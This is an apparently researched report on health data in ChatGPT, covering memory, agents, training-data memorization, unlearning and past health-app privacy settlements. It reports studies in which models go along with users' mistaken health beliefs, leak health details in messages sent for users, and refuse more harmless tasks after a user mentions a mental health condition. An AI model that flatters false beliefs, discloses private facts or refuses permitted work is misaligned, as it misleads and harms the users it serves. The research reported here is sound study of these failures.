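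Meta would be harder to test because the ads appear on Facebook and Instagram, where many other signals affect them. The companies could run a cleaner experiment by replaying past auctions with a user's health-related conversations and memories removed, and counting how often a different ad wins.

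## Can health data change what the assistant says to its user?

Dana connected her records so that they would change some answers, such as the restaurant list. They could also change answers that have little to do with food or medicine. If she asks whether to take a new job or how much insurance to buy, her diabetes may affect the advice even if neither she nor the assistant mentions it. This can happen without an ad system or an outside company, because the information only has to be in the text the model uses to write its reply.

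### How a memory reaches a new conversation

When Dana opens a new chat, the model receives more than her question. It also receives the company's instructions and, if memory is on, notes about her from earlier chats. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe the design that assistants increasingly use: software writes the notes out as text and puts them in front of the question. If M is the set of notes and q is the question, the model receives

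p = [M ‖ q],

where ‖ means that one text follows the other. In the simplest version, all the notes are there whatever the question is about.

The model instead fetches connected records with a tool when they seem relevant, so Dana's A1c result would normally stay out of a conversation about a job offer. But a note that ChatGPT saved while discussing that result would normally be included, so memory can bring health information into a conversation even if the assistant never opens the record.

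The text around the notes encourages the model to use them. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) built the prompt in *CIMemories* from a copy of ChatGPT's September 2025 memory template. In that prompt, the notes "should be considered in how a response should be constructed".

A company could instead tell the model to disregard health notes unless the question is about health. That may help, but it can't guarantee that the notes will have no effect. The model computes every word from all the text in front of it, including the instruction and the notes, and has no step that excludes part of that text. Training teaches it to give irrelevant passages little weight, but even a little weight can change a close choice between two words. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that routine replies can carry traces of memories the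 model never mentions, although the study tested only one model with one user's profile.

### Influence people want and influence they do not expect

OpenAI gives examples of health data changing ChatGPT's answers in ways most people would welcome. Someone looking for recipes may want ChatGPT to remember a food allergy, and someone with a recent injury may want gentler activities for a family weekend.

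Career advice is harder to judge. Suppose Dana asks ChatGPT whether she should leave her office job to open a small café, and it emphasizes the long hours and lost benefits and recommends staying. It might give everyone that advice, or a note about her blood sugar might have influenced the answer. If ChatGPT had first asked whether to consider her diabetes, she might have agreed that it was relevant, since losing an employer's health plan costs more when you have a regular prescription. She might also have said that she only wanted an opinion on the café.

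Health data is also relevant to only some insurance questions. Dana would want the assistant to consider her metformin when it compares health plans, but she would be surprised if the drug affected its recommendation about insuring her apartment.

Privacy researchers often analyze such cases using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which a person shared it. Dana mentioned carbohydrates while discussing a lab result, so using that fact in a recipe fits, but using it in a judgment about her career probably doesn't. The idea is less useful when people disagree about what fits, as they would about the café.

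It also matters whether she can see the influence. If the reply cited her diabetes as a reason to compare health plan prices before resigning, she could dispute the advice or delete the note. But she has nothing to object to if the reply is only slightly more cautious than it would have been without the note.

### What ChatGPT saves about people's health

How often any of this could happen depends on what goes into memory. The largest study of that question is the audit by Zaman and Hoque, cited earlier in connection with ad filters. Through the paid-task site Clickworker, the researchers recruited 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their full ChatGPT histories in February 2026, a total of 179,057 conversations. An open model from Meta, running on the researchers' own computers, read the users' side of each conversation, assigned it to one of seven health categories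 where it could, and scored its privacy risk from 1 to 5. The researchers checked 200 of the model's decisions by hand and agreed with 94 percent.

The model found personal health data in 21.31 percent of the conversations, but its definition of such data was broad. About 40 percent of those conversations were in the category for people who gave their age, sex or occupation as background to a health question. Another quarter were about diet, exercise, sleep and supplements. Another 24 percent, or about 5 percent of all conversations, were mainly about active symptoms or about stigmatized matters such as mental health, HIV or substance use. The model also had instructions to assume that any symptom, drug or lab result was the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so it probably counted some questions asked on behalf of a relative.

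The researchers then examined 7,051 memories that ChatGPT had saved for 766 of these people. They searched the message just before each one for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for typing errors. They found a request in only 4.64 percent of cases, so ChatGPT had saved most of the memories without being asked. The search would miss unusually worded requests, but these can't account for many of the rest.

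*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same result for a different group. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the 2,050 memories studied on its own initiative. The memories came from 80 regular ChatGPT users, a third in the United States and most of the rest in Europe.

OpenAI's help pages stated that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, but that it was trained not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues nevertheless found health information in the memories of 35 percent of their participants. Some of those people may have asked ChatGPT to save it, since 25 of the 80 participants had requested at least one memory. The researchers also used GPT-4o to label the memories, and its labels matched their own only 74 percent of the time. Even so, the training evidently did not keep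 health information out of ChatGPT's memories.

Estimates of the share of memories about health vary tenfold, depending on the definition. In the four-country audit, the model put 41 percent of all memories in a health category, but 62 percent of those were there for details such as age or occupation. It also gave 82 percent of all memories the lowest risk score, which its instructions reserved for text without personal health data. By that measure, only 18 percent contained any. Dash and colleagues used the narrower definition of sensitive data in European law, and by their figures about 4 percent of memories held health information.

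Zaman and Hoque also conclude that memory turns passing symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. Their evidence is a set of examples with the identifying details replaced. One entry reads "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever", followed by shortness of breath. The note is in the present tense and has no date, so a model that reads it three months later cannot tell whether the cough is gone.

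That is a flaw, but the note records symptoms and does not diagnose anything. The audit's counts also suggest that memory did not favor the most sensitive facts. Active symptoms were the main subject of 16 percent of the health conversations but only 4 percent of the health memories. For stigmatized conditions, the shares were 8 percent and 5 percent. Entries with the two highest risk scores made up about 3.6 percent of both conversations and memories.

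An undated note can still do harm if the assistant treats it as settled. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, describes this risk in mental health support, where an assistant may rely on an early, tentative impression as if it were a stable diagnosis, even when the person's current symptoms are quite different. It also describes an assistant that uses its own past reassurances to play down worsening symptoms.

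### What the donated histories can and cannot show

The logs are ChatGPT's own records, so they are strong evidence that it saved health details unprompted for ordinary users in several countries, but much weaker evidence of how often it does so for Americans, the users who can now connect their records. The rate of health disclosure varied widely even among the four countries, from about 18 percent of conversations in Nigeria to 33 percent in Brazil. The researchers suggest that Brazilians use ChatGPT more for medical guidance because public clinics there have long waits, but they did not test this.

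The donors were also young. More than three-quarters were under 35, and only nine were 55 or older, the ages at which people have the most diagnoses and prescriptions. All of them agreed to share a complete chat history, which people with the most to hide would probably refuse to do. Because the histories end in February, five months before OpenAI made connected records generally available to US users, the audit can't show what ChatGPT saves from conversations that use those records.

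The memory system has also changed since then. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 OpenAI had changed the default from a list of saved memories to a summary that it compiles in the background from many conversations, a process it calls "dreaming". Users can switch back to the old list. The new system may handle old symptoms better, because OpenAI presents it as a way to keep memory fresh. But it will be harder to check, because users no longer see individual entries by default. Account exports, which both audits depended on, also no longer seem to include those entries.

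### Notes that intrude on unrelated answers

The audits show what ChatGPT kept but not how the notes affected later answers. Pulipaka and colleagues tested that effect on 18 models. Their benchmark pairs each question with 4 to 16 invented notes about a user. In 200 cases, notes about one part of the user's life, such as work or health, could intrude on the answer to a question about another. In another 100, a good answer needs the notes. A separate model scored each reply for inappropriate use of the notes, and a case counted as a failure if any of its three replies failed.

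The middle-ranked model used notes where they didn't belong in 53 percent of the 200 cases. The table lists five of the models and how often each failed to use notes it needed.

| Model | Notes intruded on an unrelated answer | Needed notes not fully used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91% | 12% |

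These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see. The researchers used software to search for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and kept the ones that did. When they swapped the notes at random between cases, the failure rate fell to between a half and a twelfth of the original. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and ChatGPT had switched to newer ones by the summer. The differences between models are more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 used nearly all the notes it needed and misused few of the others, so using relevant notes doesn't have to conflict with ignoring irrelevant ones as badly as it does in GPT-4o.

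Another 200 cases tested whether a note about the user's beliefs would bias the answer to a neutral question. For example, if Dana's notes said she trusts cinnamon to control her blood sugar and she asked what the research shows, a model that went along with her belief would fail. Half the models failed in about 98 percent of these cases or more, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed in 59 percent. Questions about health had the lowest average failure rate, at 89 percent. For someone managing an illness, this influence may be worse than an odd remark about carbohydrates, because it confirms a mistaken belief.

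Assistants can filter out notes before the model sees them, but the selection is crude. Pulipaka and colleagues used software to score how close each note was in meaning to the question, and passed on only the notes that scored high enough. At the strictest setting, intrusions dropped from 50 percent of cases to zero, but the models failed to use needed notes in 97 percent of cases, up from 20 percent. When a second model picked the notes instead, intrusions fell from 50 to 31 percent, while failures to use needed notes rose from 19 to 27 percent. The similarity filter would probably drop Dana's diabetes note when she asks about the café, even if she would want it considered, because a business plan and a prescription are not similar subjects.

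### One sentence about mental health

A health fact can also change how much help the assistant gives. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave several models 176 harmless tasks that required multiple steps and tools. Each model did the tasks once with no information about the user, once with a short biography mentioning an office job and a liking for films, and once with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

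Claude Opus 4.5 refused 28 percent of the tasks with no biography, 38 percent with the ordinary one and 46 percent with the extra sentence added. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 19, 28 and 32 percent. GPT-5.2's average score for completing the tasks fell from 62 to 56 and then 52 percent, while GPT-5 mini's stayed near 75 percent. The refusal rates are high partly because the tasks are harmless counterparts of malicious ones, from a benchmark built to test misuse.

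For Claude Opus 4.5, the office job and the films had a slightly larger effect than the mental health condition. The extra sentence usually had a modest effect, and for some models the effect was within the range of chance. Yildirim does not claim that stigma is the cause. A model might treat the sentence as a sign of vulnerability and respond more cautiously to protect the user, who would still get less help. In a smaller test on three models, a chronic illness or a physical disability did not consistently have the same effect, so a note about diabetes may matter less than one about depression.

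### When the assistant writes to someone else

So far, only Dana sees the result. But assistants also write emails, fill in forms and send messages for their users, where a misplaced fact reaches another person. Since November, Health has also been available in dots, OpenAI's agents. In a chat, Dana reads the draft before it is sent, but when an agent sends a message for her, the recipient may be the first person to read it.

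Mireshghallah and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this situation. They invented ten people, each with about 147 recorded facts covering health, money, work and relationships, and asked models to write messages on these people's behalf to recipients such as a landlord, a bank or a doctor. They had GPT-5 judge which facts were inappropriate for which recipient from the viewpoints of people with strong, moderate and weak concern for privacy, and counted only the cases where all three judgments matched.

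Some of the resulting messages included embarrassing health details. One, to a university's financial aid office, included the date the writer's blood pressure medication was increased. Another, to a bank's loan officer, included the writer's weight loss from 102 to 85 kilograms.

GPT-5 leaked 0.1 percent of the facts it should have withheld after one task and 9.6 percent after 40. When it wrote five drafts of each message, it leaked 25.1 percent, because different drafts leaked different facts. These percentages measure the share of facts leaked at least once, not the share of messages containing a leak. The 9.6 percent figure is closer to normal use, since few people send five versions of the same email. GPT-4o leaked less than GPT-5 across five drafts, at 14.8 percent, but left out more of what the recipient needed. Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B leaked 69.1 percent.

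The results for individual recipients are more reassuring about the leaks people fear most. Across five drafts, GPT-5 shared none of the off-limits health facts with the loan officer or with a committee reviewing the person's performance at work, and it shared 0.8 percent with the financial aid office. It did much worse when health was already the subject, giving emergency room staff 25 percent of the health facts they did not need and a support group leader 21 percent. GPT-5 could usually tell whether a message should mention health, but it was much less able to tell which health details to include.

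The study's evidence is weaker because the people are invented and another model judged what each message revealed. That model counted only facts that a message stated outright, so it would have missed a broad hint. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), much of the published data lacks its labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

Telling GPT-5 to put privacy first reduced the leaks but made the messages omit necessary information. Training seems to work better. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model leaked about 26 percent of the protected facts on the same test, while a version trained to decide what suits each recipient leaked under 5 percent. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that training a model to be more helpful may teach it to volunteer details from memory, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

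Before ChatGPT shares health information through another service, OpenAI runs an extra check on whether the sharing matches what the user asked for. ChatGPT may also ask for confirmation before a sensitive step. OpenAI has testers attack these safeguards but gives no error rate.

Such a check should work well when the health information is the point of the message, as with a training plan for a running partner, but incidental details are harder to catch. Suppose Dana asks her agent to tell her manager that she needs Thursday afternoons off for the next month. The agent looks up why, finds a series of appointments at a diabetes clinic, and writes a polite, accurate email that gives the reason. Because Dana did ask for the email, the check has to detect that one clause goes beyond her request. A confirmation prompt would let her remove the clause, if her settings still produce one and she reads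 it. Once the email is sent, deleting the memory or disconnecting the clinic will not retract it.

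## Can one person's health data change the model that everyone uses?

Training a model on Dana's conversations can affect the replies that strangers get, and the effect can last after she closes her account. A single conversation usually changes a large model too little for anyone to detect. But researchers have gotten models trained on medical notes to repeat individual patients' records, so the size of the risk depends on what the company trains on and how.

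### How a conversation becomes training material

A company first trains a model on a large collection of text, then refines its behavior with smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* calls these stages pre-training and post-training, and lists information from users among the sources of training data. It does not specify how OpenAI selects chats or at which stage it uses them.

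OpenAI does not train its models on temporary chats or, by default, on business customers' chats. Consumers can also opt out, but OpenAI applies that choice only to new conversations. If Dana opts out in December, OpenAI may still train on her November conversation about her blood test.

OpenAI says it then removes identifiers from training sets "wherever possible". In April 2026 it released Privacy Filter, a small model that marks identifying text so that other software can mask it, and it uses a tuned version in its own work.

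Next, a person or another model typically grades the replies. Authorized staff may read chats to improve the models unless the user has opted out, and OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. But OpenAI also invites users to connect their medical records, which makes that advice hard for them to follow.

In the last step, fine-tuning, software adjusts the model so that it produces more replies like the ones that scored well. In the simplest version, the model goes through a good conversation and predicts each next piece of text. The software measures how poor each prediction was,

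loss = −log P(next piece | text so far),

and shifts the model's parameters to reduce the loss:

new θ = θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N.

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size, N for the number of conversations, and g₁ to g_N for the change computed from each conversation. Real training uses small batches, but the proportions are similar. Out of a million conversations, Dana's contributes about a millionth of the average.

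### The facts in the record come along

OpenAI could easily keep the synced record itself out of this process, because the record enters the conversation at a known point, as the result of a tool call. But if OpenAI deleted everything the Health connection returned, the conversation would still include ChatGPT's reply, which explains that Dana's average blood sugar is slightly above the cutoff for diabetes and higher than in the spring. Software searching for copied text would miss the reply because it contains no numbers and no phrases from the clinic. Dana's next message, which asks whether she should take more metformin, also repeats her prescription in her own words.

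If the health content were removed as well, a grader could not judge whether ChatGPT explained a lab result correctly. The training example therefore has to contain either the real result or an invented replacement.

Privacy Filter does not remove health content either. OpenAI's technical description of the filter lists eight kinds of text it detects: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers, and passwords or similar secrets. None of these covers diagnoses, drugs or test results. If Dana wrote her name, birth date and A1c in one sentence, the filter should mark her name and birth date but leave her A1c. This is deliberate, since the filter is meant to remove identifiers and often keeps details not strongly tied to a person.

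The filter also misses some identifiers. On a general test set, it found 98 percent of the identifying text. On a synthetic set of medical and legal questions, it found about 80 percent, partly because the set included unusual account numbers. Training the filter on a tenth of that set raised the figure to 96 percent. OpenAI recommends human review for medical text and has not published results for its internal version on real health chats.

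### What training leaves behind

Training on Dana's conversation could affect a model in ways that are not equally easy to prove. With verbatim memorization, the model can reproduce a passage of the conversation, and anyone who has the original can see the match. A subtler effect is detectable membership, in which the model never repeats the passage but predicts it slightly better than text it did not train on. An attacker may be able to measure that difference.

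The third effect is a diffuse shift in how the model answers other people. To measure Dana's contribution, a company would have to train the model twice, once with her conversation and once without, and compare how the two versions answer a stranger. Nobody does this for a large model, and random choices during training would probably affect the answers more than her conversation would.

A million such conversations can still change the model a lot. If people with diabetes tend to prefer reassuring replies, fine-tuning on their ratings could make the model more reassuring to everyone, including someone whose symptoms need urgent care. The model could also get better at inferring diabetes from ordinary questions. Dana can't prevent this by opting out, because other people's conversations would teach the model nearly the same things.

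### Models that repeat patient records

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce passages from its training data, some of which contained names and contact details. That year Eric Lehman and colleagues used simple methods to try to recover patients' names and conditions from BERT, a Google model they had trained on hospital notes, and recovered nothing meaningful. But BERT fills in missing words instead of writing long passages, so the result is weak evidence that chatbots wouldn't reveal patient data.

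Newer models leak more of their training data. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3 to diagnose disease, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They then had it continue each record from its opening. When the opening was about 50 pieces of text long, 2 percent of the continuations copied at least 30 consecutive pieces, or roughly 20 words, from the record. When the opening was ten times as long, 28 percent did. Before fine-tuning, the model copied such passages in 0 percent of cases with the shorter openings and 7 percent with the longer ones, presumably because hospital records share a lot of standard phrasing.

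In the 10,000 continuations, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 protected details, consisting of 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may be doctors' rather than patients'. Li and colleagues also read 200 continuations that overlapped noticeably with the records. They found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as substance use and family relationships, which standard de-identification does not cover.

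Few attackers already have the first page of a patient's record. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic attacks in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They further trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small family practices across the United States. To estimate how bad a leak could be, they left the names in and chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. They then asked the model to write a note about a patient, varying how much information they gave it about that person.

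When the prompt contained only public facts such as age, occupation and number of children, the model copied almost nothing and did no better than chance at revealing diagnoses. But 96 percent of the generated notes contained passages from the patient's real notes when the prompt included the patient's name, birth date, last visit date, doctor and clinic, which someone might learn from an appointment reminder. Those passages came from nearly three different visits on average.

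To check for leaked diagnoses, the team compared patients who had a condition with similar patients who did not, and repeated the comparison for people whose notes were not in the training data. The second comparison is needed because a model might guess correctly from age and sex alone. For patients in the training data, the AUROC for identifying a history of abortion from the generated notes was 0.91, and for HIV it was 0.82.

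About 36 percent of the copied text was harmless template material, such as section headings and lists of symptoms the patient did not have.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) reports more reassuring results for a model trained on de-identified hospital records, which were sequences of medical codes without free text. Given only a patient's demographics, the model's predictions of infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness were close to chance. Given the first 50 codes, its AUROC for these conditions rose to between 0.72 and 0.75.

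That improvement does not prove memorization. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, a diagnosis a doctor might also suspect. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old when given little more than a history of falls. The team checked such cases by changing the patient's age to see whether the prediction stayed the same, reasoning that a memorized fact would be tied to one person's details. But age also affects disease risk, so a prediction that changes with age can reflect ordinary medical knowledge rather than memorization.

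OpenAI tells users that its models do not keep copies of their training data and that ChatGPT does not "copy and paste" from it. The first statement is true in that a model contains numbers rather than stored documents, but the numbers in the Qwen model were enough to reproduce patients' notes.

ChatGPT should be much safer than that model because health chats would be a small part of its training data, and OpenAI masks names and trains its models to decline requests for private information. If the filter removed Dana's name and birth date, an appointment reminder would probably not help anyone retrieve her conversations. No published study has tested this on an assistant trained on its users' health chats.

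### Detecting whose text a model trained on

Membership inference attacks on large language models have been weak so far. Many do little better than guessing, and some that looked successful were only detecting that the texts outside the training data were newer than those in it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, asked whether the attacks did poorly because they were badly designed or because the task is hard.

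They used a method that takes a lot of computing power. The attacker trains many copies of a model, each on a random half of a collection of web pages, so about half the copies have trained on any given page. The attacker measures how well each copy predicts the page, then checks whether the target model behaves more like the copies that trained on it or the ones that did not. The team trained more than 4,000 models, with up to a billion parameters each.

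Under normal training conditions, the attack never reached an AUROC of 0.7, scoring 0.699 against a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 against the largest. Of the 1,000 pages that the attack marked most confidently as training data, 713 were in the training data, but the team could not extract any of them. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

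ChatGPT would be harder still to attack, because it is far larger and copying its training would be very expensive. The attacker would also need the text of Dana's conversation, and would learn only that OpenAI had trained on it. That would reveal little about her, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. It would reveal much more if the model had trained only on messages from a diabetes clinic, as with the heart failure patients in the ECG study.

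However, the experiment tested single web pages, not people who contribute hundreds of related conversations. It also found that texts used late in training were easier to detect, and fine-tuning happens near the end of training.

### Rare conditions and repeated sentences

Dana's privacy is partly protected because diabetes is common. Thousands of other users also take metformin and have an A1c near 7, so the model can learn to predict sentences about these facts from all of their conversations. If only one user has a particular genetic disorder and takes an unusual drug for it, her conversation may be the only one that changes the model's parameters to predict that combination, and what the model later writes about it may come largely from her.

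This reasoning is sound, but the direct evidence from health records is thin. Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted their model with codes that appeared only once in its training data and found two worrying cases in which it predicted a sensitive diagnosis. Those predictions are not surprising, because both codes were for a drug dependence or a psychiatric condition. The team also singles out people over 85, who made up about 5 percent of the patients, because they are easier to identify if a leak occurs.

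The evidence on repetition is stronger. Each time a passage recurs, it pushes the model's parameters in the same direction. Hayes and colleagues trained one model with a single pass over a full dataset and another of the same kind with two passes over half of it, so both processed the same amount of text. The attack's AUROC was 0.620 on the first model and 0.744 on the second. Medical notes are especially repetitive because doctors copy text from one visit to the next, and the patients in the Qwen experiment had an average of 14 notes each.

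Assistants can also cause repetition in the training data. If the training examples included the saved notes that accompany each new question, a sentence about Dana cutting down on carbohydrates could appear in dozens of examples, even ones where she was asking about train tickets.

OpenAI removes duplicates from its training data, which should catch a note repeated word for word. This would be less effective if Dana retold her medical history in different words in each new chat.

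### Why deletion comes too late

If Dana deletes her conversations and disconnects her clinic, OpenAI can erase its copies and leave them out of future training. But a model already trained on them holds no separate record of them that OpenAI could delete. The only sure way to remove their influence is to retrain the model without them, and *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the cost of training a large model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

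Companies replace their models often, so the effect of Dana's data might end with the current model, but it could also carry over. If OpenAI has removed the names from a training set, it may no longer be able to find her examples and leave them out when it trains the next model. It also uses existing models to write some of the training material for new ones, which could pass on a little of her influence.

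OpenAI accepts requests about personal data in its models, but suggests including details such as examples of the model's replies. Such a request would help Dana if ChatGPT gave a stranger her name and test result, but she would have no example to send if her conversations had only made the model slightly better at discussing blood sugar. An earlier OpenAI document describes removing verifiable personal data from a model's outputs, which can stop a reply without undoing the training that produced it.

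In machine unlearning, researchers try to remove the effects of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch. A common approach is to train the model further so that it becomes less likely to produce the unwanted text, while also training it on other material to preserve its general abilities. Interest in the idea grew partly from the "right to be forgotten" in privacy law.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can pass the usual unlearning tests and still reveal the information it was supposed to forget when someone rewords the question or asks it to play a role. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger in which further training brought back more than 88 percent of the supposedly removed knowledge. That result suggests that unlearning mostly hid the knowledge. Companies keep training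 their models after release, so they would have to check whether ordinary updates also restored removed information.

Unlearning can also damage knowledge the model should keep. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* points out that the usual benchmarks test for damage in subjects far from the deleted material and can miss serious losses in closely related knowledge. Removing Dana's conversation about her A1c could therefore make the model worse at explaining A1c results to other people, even while its scores in history and law stayed high. Unlearning also needs specific material to target, so it offers little help with a diffuse shift caused by a million conversations.

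### The case for training on health conversations

Training on real cases can make a model better at medicine. In the Yale experiment, the model's first diagnosis was correct for 54.8 percent of patients after fine-tuning, up from 48.6 percent. The gain was 11 percentage points in cardiology and nearly 13 in kidney medicine. Li and colleagues also found useful memorization, such as accurate recall of drug instructions, in models trained on medical texts.

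Hospital records differ from chats, so this is indirect evidence for OpenAI's plan. People with rare diseases might benefit most, since less is written about their conditions, but a model is also most likely to memorize their conversations.

A developer can't avoid memorization just by stopping training early. In the Yale experiment, memorization increased substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Three more passes raised the copying rate from 7.5 to 11.6 percent and made the diagnoses worse, so stopping at the seventh still helped. Memorized text can also survive later training. When the team fine-tuned a different model on new medical tasks, the model retained up to 87 percent of the passages it had memorized earlier.

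Filtering and removing duplicates probably eliminate most of the worst risk, that someone types Dana's name and gets her lab result. OpenAI has not published tests of its models for memorized health chats, so how much of the risk remains is unknown. The company could easily run such a test by planting invented patients in the training data, some mentioned once and some many times, and then trying to extract their details with the prompts that Ronaghi and colleagues used.

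Neither measure reduces the diffuse shift in the model, which is the purpose of training on the conversations. Without differentially private training, which limits any one person's effect on the model, the main protection against this shift is choosing not to contribute conversations.

If OpenAI asked for volunteers instead, it might still get enough conversations. The Yale team got its improvement from 10,000 records. If one in a thousand of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each week agreed, OpenAI would have more than 300,000 contributors. People with stigmatized conditions would probably be underrepresented among them, so the model might improve least for those people. OpenAI could partly make up for this by paying for records from consenting patients or by having physicians write the missing cases.

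## How have earlier promises about personal data fared?

Health in ChatGPT is less than a year old, so it has almost no record to judge. But other companies have been promising for more than a decade to keep certain personal data away from advertisers or from a parent company, and many of those promises failed. In the failures below, the company typically added code, changed a setting, rewrote its terms or got a new owner, and none of them required a hacker.

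### Tracking code in health apps

Flo, a period and fertility tracker used by more than 100 million people, told users it would not share information about their cycles, pregnancies or symptoms, according to Muoio in *Fertility app Flo Health settles with FTC over sensitive data sharing complaint*. The FTC (2021) alleged that Flo had disclosed health data from millions of them to outside marketing and analytics services, including Facebook's and Google's. Users also sued, and because their case reached a jury, it produced an unusually detailed account of how the data got out.

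Flo's programmers built Facebook's software development kit (SDK) into the app. This ready-made code measured how people used an app and helped the app's maker advertise. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) describes, based on expert testimony, how survey answers reached Facebook. New users had to fill in a survey that first asked what they wanted from the app. If a woman chose "I want to get pregnant" and tapped "Next", Flo's code recorded an event called R_CHOOSE_GOAL with the value GOAL:GET_PREGNANT. It then called Facebook's code, which sent the event and its value to Facebook's servers, along with identifiers for her phone that Facebook could use to find her profile. This took microseconds, and nothing on the screen revealed it.

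Some later answers revealed less. When she entered the date of her last period, the SDK sent only the word "known". But Flo then calculated where she was in her cycle, and the SDK sent that too, as a day number and a label such as "after+fertility+window". It also sent her age. Facebook therefore got derived data, as labels that Flo's programmers had written to track what people did in the app. The conversation titles that ChatGPT's pages sent to Meta were similar.

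Flo did not stop sharing users' health information until a news article exposed the practice in February 2019 and hundreds of users complained. Under the settlement, which the FTC made final in June 2021, Flo had to get users' consent before sharing their health information and submit to an independent privacy review, but it did not have to pay a fine.

The users' lawsuit cost the companies more. Google and the analytics company Flurry settled before the trial, and Flo settled during it. Together they agreed to pay $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by the users' law firm, Labaton Keller Sucharow. Flo, which made the promise, is paying $8 million, while Google, which received the data, is paying $48 million. On October 29, 2026, the judge said he would give the deals final approval, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App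 Deal*.

Meta let the case go to a verdict, and on August 1, 2025, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury found that it had eavesdropped on or recorded users' communications without their consent. Meta disagrees with the verdict, according to Straight Arrow News' *Federal jury finds Meta illegally farmed data from Flo period-tracker app*. Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) reported that the users' lawyers estimate there could be 1.6 million claimants. California law allows $5,000 per violation. Dinzeo and Swift (2026) write in *Meta’s litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion* that Meta could owe up to $6 billion.

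The FTC settled four similar cases in 2023 and 2024.

| Company | Promise | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodRx, drug discounts | Never to share health information with advertisers | It shared users' medications and conditions with Facebook, Google, Criteo and others | February 2023: $1.5 million penalty |
| Premom, ovulation tracker | To collect only "nonidentifiable information" for analytics | It shared health data that others could trace to individuals | May 2023: $100,000 penalty |
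| BetterHelp, online counseling | To use or disclose health data only for limited purposes | It sent email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest | July 2023: $7.8 million, for partial refunds |
| Cerebral, online mental health care | To provide "safe, secure, and discreet" services | It gave data on nearly 3.2 million people to LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok and others | April 2024: more than $7 million, mostly for refunds |

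The FTC's orders stopped all four companies from sharing health data for most or all advertising. GoodRx admitted no wrongdoing (Olsen, *GoodRx shared health data with Google and Facebook, FTC says*), and BetterHelp said its settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing (Fortune, 2023).

GoodRx left tracking code on its site, and the FTC alleged that in August 2019 it also made lists of people who had bought particular drugs, such as those for heart disease and blood pressure. It uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising IDs to Facebook, which matched them to profiles. GoodRx then showed them health ads on Facebook and Instagram. The company apparently had no working rules to back its promise to users, because the FTC found that it had no adequate written policy on data sharing until a consumer watchdog exposed it in February 2020.

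GoodRx also displayed a seal that falsely suggested it complied with HIPAA. The Markup (2023) reported that on the day the FTC announced its action, GoodRx's privacy policy still allowed it to use trackers to help Facebook and Google target people with ads. The FTC replied that GoodRx would have to follow the order once a judge approved it.

Easy Healthcare, the maker of the fertility app Premom, promised to de-identify users' data, but the FTC found that the outside services receiving it could trace it to a real person, a problem familiar from research on re-identification. CBS News' *Settlement reached after fertility app Premom shared user health data* reports that the recipients included Google and marketing and analytics firms based in China. According to the law firm Choate, the settlement total was $950,000, including the claims of two states, the District of Columbia and private plaintiffs.

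Cerebral's case shows that a HIPAA label does not guarantee that health data stays private. Unlike Flo, Cerebral provided medical care, and it reported the disclosure to the US health department as a HIPAA breach. The law gave its patients a right to be told about the breach, but only after the trackers had sent their data.

### Rules for outside developers

In the Flo case, Meta argued, among other defenses, that its contract forbade app makers to send it health information. The judge held that the jury could give more weight to what Meta did than to the contract. A Meta privacy manager testified that he had known since 2016 that Meta's SDK could transmit health information, and an expert testified that Meta could have cut off every health app. Meta did not restrict health data until several months after February 2019, and the judge noted evidence that it acted only after bad press.

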